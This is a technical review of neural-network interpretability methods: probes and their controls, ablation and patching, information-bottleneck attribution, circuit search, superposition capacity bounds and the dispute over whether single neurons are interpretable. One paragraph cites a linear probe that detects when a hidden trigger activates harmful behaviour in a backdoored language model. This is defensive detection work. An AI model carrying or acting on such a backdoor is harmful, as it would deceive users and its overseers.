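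Sometimes a probe finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used prompts that assign a word to each of several names, add some distracting text and then ask for one name's word. On questions that the language model gpt-oss-20B got wrong, a probe of its activations found the correct word 73% of the time. This result does not by itself show that the model loses the answer between its activations and its output scores.

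Let Z be the correct word, R the final activation, S the scores for the candidate words and Ẑ the word with the highest score. Since S depends only on R, and Ẑ only on S, the data processing inequality gives

H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ).

The difference between the first two terms is the information lost when the model computes the scores, and the difference between the last two is the information lost when it reports only the highest-scoring answer. Comparing a probe of R with the model's answer mixes the two losses.

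Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the scores lose nothing. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let R equal Z, and let the scores for 0 and 1 be

S = (0, Z − 2).

The scores are (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The first score is always higher, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. But the second score determines Z exactly. The entropy of Z is 0 bits given R, 0 bits given the scores, and 1 bit given the answer, so the model loses the whole bit when it selects the higher score. A probe of R or a decoder of the scores would recover Z correctly in every case the model gets wrong.

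Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether Pythia-1.4B loses information between its final activation and its scores. On 193 errors the model made at the end of pretraining, a decoder trained on the final activation was right 14% of the time and one trained on the scores was right 18% of the time, with no detectable difference in log loss. This is weak evidence that the scores keep all the information, because choosing at random among the six words in the prompt would be right 17% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the decoders had only 20 training examples per word.

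Steering had a clearer effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector pointing from the model's chosen word towards the one the probe had decoded. At the same stage of training, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 21. The later layers therefore respond to this direction, but the experiment does not show that the unmodified model relies on it.

### Controls for probes

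A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this by also training the probe on random labels. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

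On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points lower.

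*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that the activations do not encode the random labels. Each random label is a function of the word, so activations that identify the word also determine its label. Selectivity gives useful information about how easily a probe can memorise words from the activations, but it does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from the probe alone.

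Researchers can design a random-label control to test for a shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat their controls.

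Randomly initialised networks test something else, namely whether training produced the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on B networks with random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

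Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random networks. Only the middle layers were distinguishable when the probes were for parts of speech. Layers that were not distinguishable may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random layers.

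A probe for one property may be detecting another that correlates with it. For example, many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar may be detecting the words themselves. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the probe. They predict the activations from several known properties, then leave one out and measure how much worse the prediction gets. This measures what a property explains beyond the others, but Shen and colleagues point out that it can't show what the model uses.

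### What a successful probe establishes

A probe that works on new data, with controls for shortcuts, shows that the information is present. Its accuracy also gives a lower bound on the amount of information in bits. In the counting network, 90% accuracy on ten equally common counts requires at least 2.5 of the possible 3.3 bits. The final-layer object tokens therefore contain most of the information about the count, even though patching them has no effect.

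For some purposes, it is enough to know that information can be decoded. Shen and colleagues call decoding indispensable for checking whether a model stores sensitive information. Their probe identified speakers from a speech model's activations with 94.5% balanced accuracy, which is a privacy risk whether or not the model uses the speaker's identity.

Barez and colleagues similarly defend probes as detectors. They describe a linear probe that detected when a hidden trigger had activated harmful behaviour in a language model, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. A safety filter only has to detect this state, but it may fail in new situations if the probe depends on a correlation that no longer holds.

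A failed probe does not show that information is absent or unused, and a successful probe may not show where to intervene. In one model from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe that read the full activation separated two tasks at every layer because the tasks used different words. A probe restricted to one direction narrowed the search to an early range of layers, and interventions then had the largest effect at layer 5.

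### Where interventions mislead

Interventions can miss information that a network does use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still holds X, and the same is true for B. A researcher who set only one component at a time to 0 would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which reveals A's influence.

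Other parts of a network may also compensate for the damage. When researchers remove attention heads from language models, later components can partly restore the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with findings from neuroscience. Silencing one side of a motor planning area in mice disturbed its activity only briefly, but when researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the planning period ended. An unchanged output after one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role.

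Interventions can also wrongly suggest that a network uses a property. Removing one property may remove others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues suspected this for grammatical relations, because BERT's accuracy recovered only to 73.8% when they gave it the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Patching part of an activation can also switch on a pathway that the network does not normally use for the task. Hu and colleagues add that an intervention can show that a component affects the output without showing what the component computes. In the scrambled colour code, patching the token that holds s can change the colour answer even though the token represents shape.

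Finally, an edit may put the network in a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range, and cites experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. The paper argues that this can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network responds. In the counting network, patching the square combined a token from a two-object run with the remaining tokens of a one-object run. No image is likely to produce that combination, so the switched answer may partly reflect how the network handles inconsistent evidence rather than how it normally counts.

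## Adding noise inside a network to find what it needs

Patching and ablation usually test one component at a time, and the researcher has to choose which. Information bottleneck attribution adds noise to a whole layer and searches for the most noise it can add while the network still gives the right answer. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to make heatmaps for image classifiers. These heatmaps score each region of a picture by how much it contributes to the answer. The scores are in bits, whereas most heatmap methods give scores without a unit, and a score of zero guarantees that the network does not need the region.

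### Trading signal for noise

Let R be the activations at one layer of a trained network. Schulz and colleagues replace them with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Here ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R, estimated from many images. Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the next layer receives the original activation, and at λ = 0 it receives only noise.

The network's weights stay fixed. For each image, gradient descent adjusts λ to minimise

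classification loss + β · information cost.

The loss is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and β sets how heavily the loss penalizes the information that passes through. Every λ starts at about 0.993, which leaves the signal almost intact. Ten steps of gradient descent then add noise wherever the network can predict the label without the signal. Schulz and colleagues draw the heatmap by adding up the information in all the features at each position and enlarging the result to the size of the image.

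### What a bit on the heatmap measures

The information that gets through is

I(R;Z) = E_R D[P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z)],

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and E_R is an average over R. Nobody has a formula for P(Z), the distribution of the noisy activations over all images. Schulz and colleagues therefore bring in a stand-in, Q(Z), which treats the activations as independent Gaussians with the mean and variance of R. Multiplying and dividing by Q(Z) inside the logarithm gives

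I(R;Z) = E_R D[P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z)] − D[P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)].

A divergence is never negative, so the first term is at least as large as the mutual information. The method uses this term as the information penalty. It overestimates the mutual information by the second term, which measures how badly Q(Z) fits the true distribution.

For one unit with mean μ, standard deviation σ and activation r, the cost in bits is

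log₂[1/(1 − λ)] + [(1 − λ)² + λ²(r − μ)²/σ² − 1] / (2 ln 2).

Suppose that R has mean 0 and variance 1, that r is 2 for this image, and that λ is 0.5. The first part is 1 bit and the second is 0.25/1.386, or 0.18 bits, so the total is about 1.18 bits. With the same λ, an activation of 0 gives 0.46 bits, since learning that a unit is near its mean is also information. The average over all values of r is 0.64 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.50 bits. The average is higher because an equal mix of signal and noise has a variance of 0.5, while Q(Z) assumes a variance of 1.

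The excess can be much larger for a whole layer. The layer that Schulz and colleagues used in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, has about 400,000 activations. At the setting they recommend, the estimate averages around 0.1 per activation, or tens of thousands of bits in total, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits. Some of the excess is double counting, because neighbouring activations often carry the same information and Q(Z) treats them as independent. The method also can't recode the activations more compactly, because it can only turn each one up or down. The bits are therefore useful for comparing regions, but they do not measure how much information the network needs.

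### Comparison with other heatmaps

Schulz and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50 and on VGG-16, an older 16-layer network. One test used 11,849 photographs in which a box marks the object. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the heatmap's n highest pixels that lie inside it. Another, the degradation test, covered the picture tile by tile, once starting with the highest-scored tiles and once with the lowest. Each run gives a curve of the network's confidence, and the score is the area between the two curves. A higher score is better in both tests.

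| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.453 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| Bottleneck, λ fitted to each image | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Bottleneck, λ predicted by a second network | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

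The degradation scores are for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels. With tiles of 8 by 8, the fitted bottleneck scored slightly better on both networks.

Its large lead is in the box test, which scores a heatmap on how well it finds the object, whether or not the network relies on that object. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights the tracks in a picture of a locomotive. If the network recognises locomotives by their tracks, that heatmap is correct but would still score badly. The degradation test comes closer to measuring causal use, and on it the lead over Guided Grad-CAM is small or absent. The heatmaps also changed considerably when Schulz and colleagues randomised the network's last layer. Heatmaps from two rival methods stayed similar even when much of the network was random, so those heatmaps can hardly explain what the network had learned.

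Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. The method beat two competing methods in degradation tests on four datasets.

### What a score of zero guarantees

A region scores exactly zero only if λ is 0 for all its activations. The network then produced its answer with only noise in that region, so the rest of the picture was sufficient. Schulz and colleagues describe such regions as not necessary for the decision, but add that the information "might still be used when no noise is added".

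The difference matters when cues are redundant. Suppose a picture contains two dogs, each detected by a separate unit. Both units have mean 0 and variance 1 across all pictures, both have the value 3 for this one, and the network outputs "dog" if either exceeds 1.5. With λ = 0.7 for the left unit and λ = 0 for the right, the network outputs "dog" 98% of the time, with an information penalty of 4.3 bits. Using the same λ for both units would raise the penalty to 6.8 bits for the same success rate. The mask with the lowest penalty at that success rate therefore keeps one dog and gives the other a score close to zero.

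Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard evidence when a picture contains several objects of the same class. In a picture of two dogs, it may keep the first and discard the second, and another run could just as well do the reverse. The network doesn't ignore the discarded dog, which is enough for the right answer if someone paints over the other.

A network can also depend on a unit that carries no information. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every picture, and later layers fail if it outputs 0. The matching noise is also always 5, so gradient descent can set λ to 0 without changing the network's output, and the unit scores zero bits. Setting the unit to 0 would reveal the dependence, as would a bottleneck with noise centred on 0 instead of on the unit's mean.

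The heatmap also depends on the weight β. ResNet-50 labelled 98% of images correctly at β = 10/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer, and 43% at 100/k. At 1,000/k and above, the noise destroyed all the information and the heatmap was uniform. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) objects that different values of β can produce entirely different explanations. The choice of layer matters too, and later layers give blurrier heatmaps because they have fewer positions.

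### Explaining an answer the network did not give

ResNet-50 labelled 76% of the images correctly without noise, and all of them correctly with λ fitted at β = 1/k. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the removal of evidence against the right label. But the fit uses the correct label and can steer the network towards it, so for roughly a quarter of the images, the heatmap explains an answer that the network did not originally give. At β = 10/k, accuracy was 98% when λ was fitted to each image, but 66% when a second network predicted λ from the activations.

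A similar problem arises in models that match pictures with captions, where researchers fit the bottleneck to the caption. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) argue in *TIB* that the usual objective produces "forced explanations" when the caption does not describe the picture, because it fits every pair equally strongly. Their version learns an uncertainty for each pair and fits uncertain pairs less strongly. On pictures with a known target object, its heatmaps overlapped the object by 16.3% for matching captions and 11.8% for captions with altered details. These overlaps are higher than the 14.2% and 8.7% reached by M2IB, an earlier bottleneck method, but still low.

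### Circuits in language models

Researchers can use the same formula to search for a circuit, a small set of a network's components that is enough to perform a task. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to every attention head of the language model GPT-2 or, in a finer version, to every connection between components. Each head or connection has a single λ for the whole task, and gradient descent fits all the λ values together. The loss compares the noisy model's output with the original model's, so the circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes too. The components with the highest λ form the circuit.

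Bian and colleagues used two tasks that others had studied by patching. In one, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". In the other, a war begins in 1741, and the model is given "17" as the start of the year it ended and has to add two digits above 41. On the names task, their method recovered the published circuit better than three other methods. On the years task, it did worse than ACDC, an automated form of patching that removes connections one by one, especially when the circuit could contain only a few heads. For circuits made of connections, it did better than the methods it was compared with on both tasks. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, it performed about as well as a fast approximation to patching, with circuits that kept 30,000 to 70,000 of 2.2 million connections.

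The contribution of the information penalty is less clear. On the names task, removing it made the results only slightly worse, while removing the comparison of outputs made them much worse. On the years task, replacing it with a penalty on the number of active heads gave clearly worse results for all but the smallest circuits. The printed formula for the penalty also does not follow from the derivation. It replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, which is undefined because the sum is negative. The experiments support the method as a way to search for circuits, but the paper does not establish that its penalty bounds the number of bits.

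### Noise compared with patching

Patching requires a second prompt for each task. Bian and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can search for a circuit without one. They still use altered prompts, such as the same sentence with other names, to test the finished circuit, replacing the activations of the heads outside it with activations from those prompts.

Choosing the second prompt takes extra work, but it lets a researcher ask a narrower question. Changing only the names keeps the grammar the same, so patching can single out the components that carry the name. Gaussian noise erases everything that varies in a component, so a high λ does not show which part of that variation the task needs.

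Each approach also has its own blind spots. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of logic gates. An OR gate switches on if either input is on, as in the network with two dogs, while an AND gate needs both. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a normal run, and denoising copies a normal activation into a corrupted run. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains why noising recovers complete AND gates but not OR gates, and why denoising does the reverse. Adding the bottleneck to the comparison gives the following for a gate whose two inputs are both on:

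| Method | Inputs found at an OR gate | Inputs found at an AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise bottleneck | One | Both |
| Noising one input at a time | Neither | Both |
| Denoising one input at a time | Both | Neither |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proposes combining noising and denoising, but one can also look for backups directly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) first used patching to find connections sufficient for a task about whether things are animate. It then removed those connections from the full model, compared the damage with that from random removals of the same size, and searched what remained for another circuit. It found no strong backup, which supports the claim that the model needed the original connections. A bottleneck study could run the same check by covering the first dog and fitting λ again.

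Different circuits can be sufficient for the same task, so two methods can give different results without either being wrong. *ApproxBrain* (2026) makes this point about simulated nervous systems, and adds that whether a circuit is sufficient depends on the kind of intervention and the range of inputs.

### Training with the noise in place

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, raises a more basic concern, which is that noise added after training tests a network under conditions it was not trained for. The alternative is to train a new network with the bottlenecks already installed. In the distributed information bottleneck, each input Xᵢ has its own noisy channel Uᵢ, and training minimises

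β Σ I(Uᵢ;Xᵢ) − I(U;Y),

where U is all the channels together. A single channel for the whole input could simply carry the answer, without any indication of which inputs it came from. Separate channels prevent this because no channel has access to the other inputs.

In *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, Murphy and Bassett (2023) tested the method on a logic circuit with ten binary inputs and one output. They raised β gradually during a single training run. When the network could use only a little information, that information came from the input that passed through the fewest gates on the way to the output. The run identified most of the best subsets of inputs without testing all 1,024 possible subsets. The method also works when inputs are useless alone. In a circuit built only from XOR gates, any two of the three inputs give 0 bits about the output, while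 all three together determine it, and the network drew information equally from all three.

Murphy and Bassett call the divergence used as a penalty a "rather poor estimate" of mutual information. They use it only for training, then measure the information in each channel with upper and lower bounds about 0.01 bits apart. The bounds can be this close because most channels carry no more than about two bits, whereas a whole layer of an image classifier carries more.

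In *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022), the same researchers predicted how many bicycles people would rent from the date, time and weather. With two bits of information in total, the network could distinguish commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and could partly tell hot from cold. With four bits, it also distinguished working days from days off and predicted about as well as linear models that had all the data. The results show which distinctions were available to the network, but not how it combined them. Murphy and Bassett warn that the method cannot support claims about how changing an input would change the output, and that its results are easy to over-interpret.

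Murphy (2026) moved the channels inside the network, to all 36 attention heads of a small vision transformer that sorts photographs into 100 classes. β controls how much information the image patches can exchange. Accuracy was 69.2% without any attention and 78.2% in the unmodified network. At β = 10, only one head transmitted any information, and 99% of patches received an update of less than about 0.7 bits.

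That head seemed to mark patches that recur elsewhere in the picture. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch into other places. As the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64, the head's signal moved further in the same direction. An active head from a less restricted network showed no such pattern, and that head did not appear to detect repetition. Networks trained from two other random starting points also developed a head that appeared to respond to repetition.

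A penalty during training has an advantage over a probe as evidence of function, because an open channel adds to the loss and training tends to close it unless the information improves the predictions. Sending unused copies, like the count that the object tokens held in the last layers of Huang and Chang's network, would add to the loss. The repetition signal reappeared more weakly in networks with looser limits, but Murphy compared only heads that had bottlenecks, so it is unknown whether an ordinary vision transformer computes the same thing.

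## Storing many features in few dimensions versus computing with them

Murphy's channels limited the number of bits that could pass between parts of an image. A language model's residual stream has a limited number of dimensions instead, and superposition is the leading explanation of how it could hold so many features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. In superposition, each feature has its own direction, and letting directions overlap slightly makes room for more of them. The number of directions measures only how many features the layer can store, and computing new features from the stored ones takes far more resources.

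### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network small enough to show superposition directly. It squeezes n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The entry of WᵀW for two features is the dot product of their directions, so if the directions overlap, each feature leaks into the reading of the other, which is called interference. A negative bias b lets the ReLU set small false readings to zero.

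For some values of n and m the directions form a regular polygon, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes. Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. The cosine is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs. If every column has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, the network returns the following:

| Features present, at strength 1 | What the network returns |
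|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 1 at strength 1 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | Features 1 and 2, each at 1.45 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | Feature 2 at 0.45 |

The toy model recovers a single feature at full strength perfectly. When two neighbouring features are active together, it recovers both too strongly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, it recovers neither and outputs a feature that was absent. No better decoder could fix this last error, because directions 1 and 3 add up to exactly the vector for feature 2 at strength 0.62, which is also a valid input, since features can take any value from 0 to 1.

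Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that each one is usually zero. If each of the five is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 2.3% of inputs. At 50%, they occur together in 81%. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows the effect in networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. When all features were always present, the networks stored only 5. They stored more when features were sparser, and when features were sparse enough, they stored all 20 in superposition.

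*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and describes an intermediate regime in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but drops others, whose vectors shrink to almost nothing. A layer can therefore store fewer features than it has room for.

### Counting directions

Spaces with thousands of dimensions are much roomier. Draw k random unit vectors in d dimensions. For any one pair, the chance that the overlap (the size of the cosine between them) exceeds ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above the limit is less than k²·exp(−dε²/2). This expression equals 1 when

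k = exp(dε²/4),

so at least one arrangement of that many vectors has no pair above the limit. For d = 4,096, a common width for language models, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at an overlap of 0.1 and about 6×10¹⁷ at 0.2. These are guaranteed minimums, since a careful arrangement can fit more vectors than a random one.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, adjusted this kind of estimate for trained models. Guha used gradient descent to arrange up to 32,000 vectors so that their largest overlap was as small as possible. The results fit the formula

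k ≤ d · exp(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.29,

with an average error of 8%, compared with 975% for the random-vector formula after refitting its constant. To choose ε for a real model, Guha took the average overlap between the vectors for its tokens and added two standard deviations. This gives 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. A version of the formula with four fitted constants then gives room for about 40 million directions. The random-vector formula gives 277 with its best-fitting constant, although the model has 32,000 tokens, and Guha concludes that training packs vectors far more tightly than chance.

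That conclusion does not follow. The formulas limit the largest overlap among all pairs, but if overlaps follow a bell curve, about 2% of pairs lie more than two standard deviations above the average, which would be some 12 million pairs for Llama 2 7B. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap near 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's rule would give them an ε of 0.031 regardless of how many vectors there were. By this measure, the trained vectors overlap more than random ones.

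The 40 million figure is also a long extrapolation from 32,000 vectors. The formula with one constant fits the same data nearly as well but gives about 2 billion. Guha calls the absolute values unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Guha also stresses that the values describe how many features the geometry permits, and that a model may have learned far fewer.

To convert a number of feature directions into bits, one must know how many features are active at once. If exactly one of 28,000 equally likely features is active, the layer needs to hold 14.8 bits. If one of 6×10¹⁷ is active, it still needs only 59 bits. If any ten of the 28,000 are active, it needs 126 bits, and interference also grows. At an overlap of 0.1, ten active features could in the worst case produce a false reading as strong as a real one. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and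 the false reading is typically no more than about 0.3 times as strong as a real one.

### The cost of a new feature

Suppose a layer stores "red" and "square" as separate features, each 0 or 1, and the network needs the new feature "red square". One neuron can compute it as ReLU(red + square − 1), which is 1 only if both are present. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and computing them all this way would take one neuron for each pair.

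Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call this task the universal AND. It has m inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and one output for every pair. Each neuron can help compute many of these outputs. In a simple version, each of 10,000 neurons connects to a random tenth of 1,000 inputs, counts how many of them are on, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. For any two inputs A and B, about 100 neurons connect to both, and their average output shows whether both are on. If only A and B are on, each of these neurons outputs 1. If A is on with another input C, only the neurons that also connect to C are active, so the average is about 0.1. If at most two inputs are on, a threshold of one half gives the right answer for all 499,500 pairs.

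However, this count leaves out the readout. It needs its own weights for every pair, and a real layer would have to fit the results back into a narrow vector before the next layer could use them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, therefore require the inputs, the neurons and the outputs all to be in superposition. Their task is to compute a specified list of m′ pairs, and they prove three things about it:

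- For most lists, the network's weights must contain at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits.
- If the layers are square and each weight has a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.
- On the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons are enough to compute the list without errors, provided the number of active inputs stays below a fixed limit.

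By their account, the construction by Hänni and colleagues needs about m′^(2/3) neurons, apart from logarithmic factors, when its inputs are in superposition.

The lower bound comes from counting. A network with B bits of weights can compute at most 2^B different functions, and there are about (m²/2)^m′ ordered lists of m′ pairs from m inputs, so most lists need about m′·log₂(m²/2) bits. For example, a single layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at 8 bits each has 134 million bits. If there are as many outputs as inputs, that is enough for at most about 3.2 million arbitrary pairs. The same 4,096 dimensions can hold at least 6×10¹⁷ directions at an overlap of 0.2, but at an overlap of 0.1 the guaranteed number is only 28,000. At this width, whether the layer can store more features than it can compute therefore depends on how much interference the network tolerates. As the width grows, the number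 of directions that fit at a fixed overlap grows exponentially, while the number of pairs the layer can compute grows slightly slower than the square of the width.

The same lower bound applies to moving every stored feature to a different feature's direction in some arbitrary order, a task that involves no logic. The weights need many bits because they have to specify which feature goes where. A task that a short rule can describe may need fewer bits, because the bound holds for most assignments but not all of them. Adler and Shavit caution that their sharpest bounds assume a fixed order of outputs and may be too high when order doesn't matter.

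Their construction gives each wanted pair of inputs its own random set of neurons, which may overlap with other sets. Both inputs go to that set, the network subtracts 1, and a ReLU leaves the set active only if both are on. Further steps average out the noise from overlapping sets and round small values to zero, so a network can stack many such layers without errors building up. With v active inputs, the number of neurons rises by a factor of about v·2^v·log m. For ten active inputs, v·2^v alone is 10,240. This increase applies to one particular method, and a better one may exist, but under this method sparsity is even more valuable for computing than for storage.

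### What small trained networks learn

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a toy model in which training seemed to have found such weights. The model had 50 ReLU neurons but appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions, one for each input feature. They called this compressed computation.

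*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced the network's apparent success to the training targets, which contained a fixed mixture of the other features as well as the 100 functions. When the researchers reduced the mixture, the trained network lost its advantage over a simple solution that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. Establishing computation in superposition therefore requires showing that the network outperforms this simple solution, as well as having more target functions than neurons.

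*Compressed Computation* (2025), a separate work with a similar title, trained one-layer networks on the universal AND. The networks learned dense circuits in which every neuron contributes to every output, whereas the proofs use random sparse connections. So even when a small network shares neurons among many computations, the known constructions may be a poor guide to how it does so.

### The dispute over single neurons

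If networks compute in superposition, most single neurons should be hard to describe. In the universal AND example, each neuron connects to 100 inputs, so it takes part in 4,950 pairs of inputs that have nothing else in common. Researchers had long thought real neurons looked like this. Their most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This impression is one reason the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

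In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, which he had helped produce. One well-known circuit seemed to store a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Although the car information could be decoded from the dog neurons, the network did not use it in the way the superposition account required.

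Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. The most direct test was to vary the network's size, because superposition predicts that a smaller network will put unrelated features on the same neuron. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata instead found that smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

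For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimate that about 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. As Cammarata acknowledges, these percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron in the essay first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as a single function that has branched out, but another rater might count two. Cammarata presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

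According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence because it includes interventions. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, known as experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team also used written descriptions of neurons to simulate the neurons' strong activations. Putting the simulated values into the model undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron. A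 description that does this captures much of what the neuron contributes to the rest of the model, though Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far the sparsity result generalises. For 23 open models, the reply measured how many neurons have to stay on for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear meaning, following 286,000 of them for a single token is a formidable task. The reply has not yet tested the 90% estimate. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks in addition whether the descriptions would hold for unusual texts, such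 as gibberish or attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Narrower tasks may need far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

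Whether a neuron looks tangled also depends on whether one examines its inputs or its output. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic research programme, considers both this vector and the texts that activate the neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the fourth Gospel. The texts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

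In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that changing a fact usually takes edits to many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. This is evidence against an arbitrary code, in which a fact could be spread over unrelated neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

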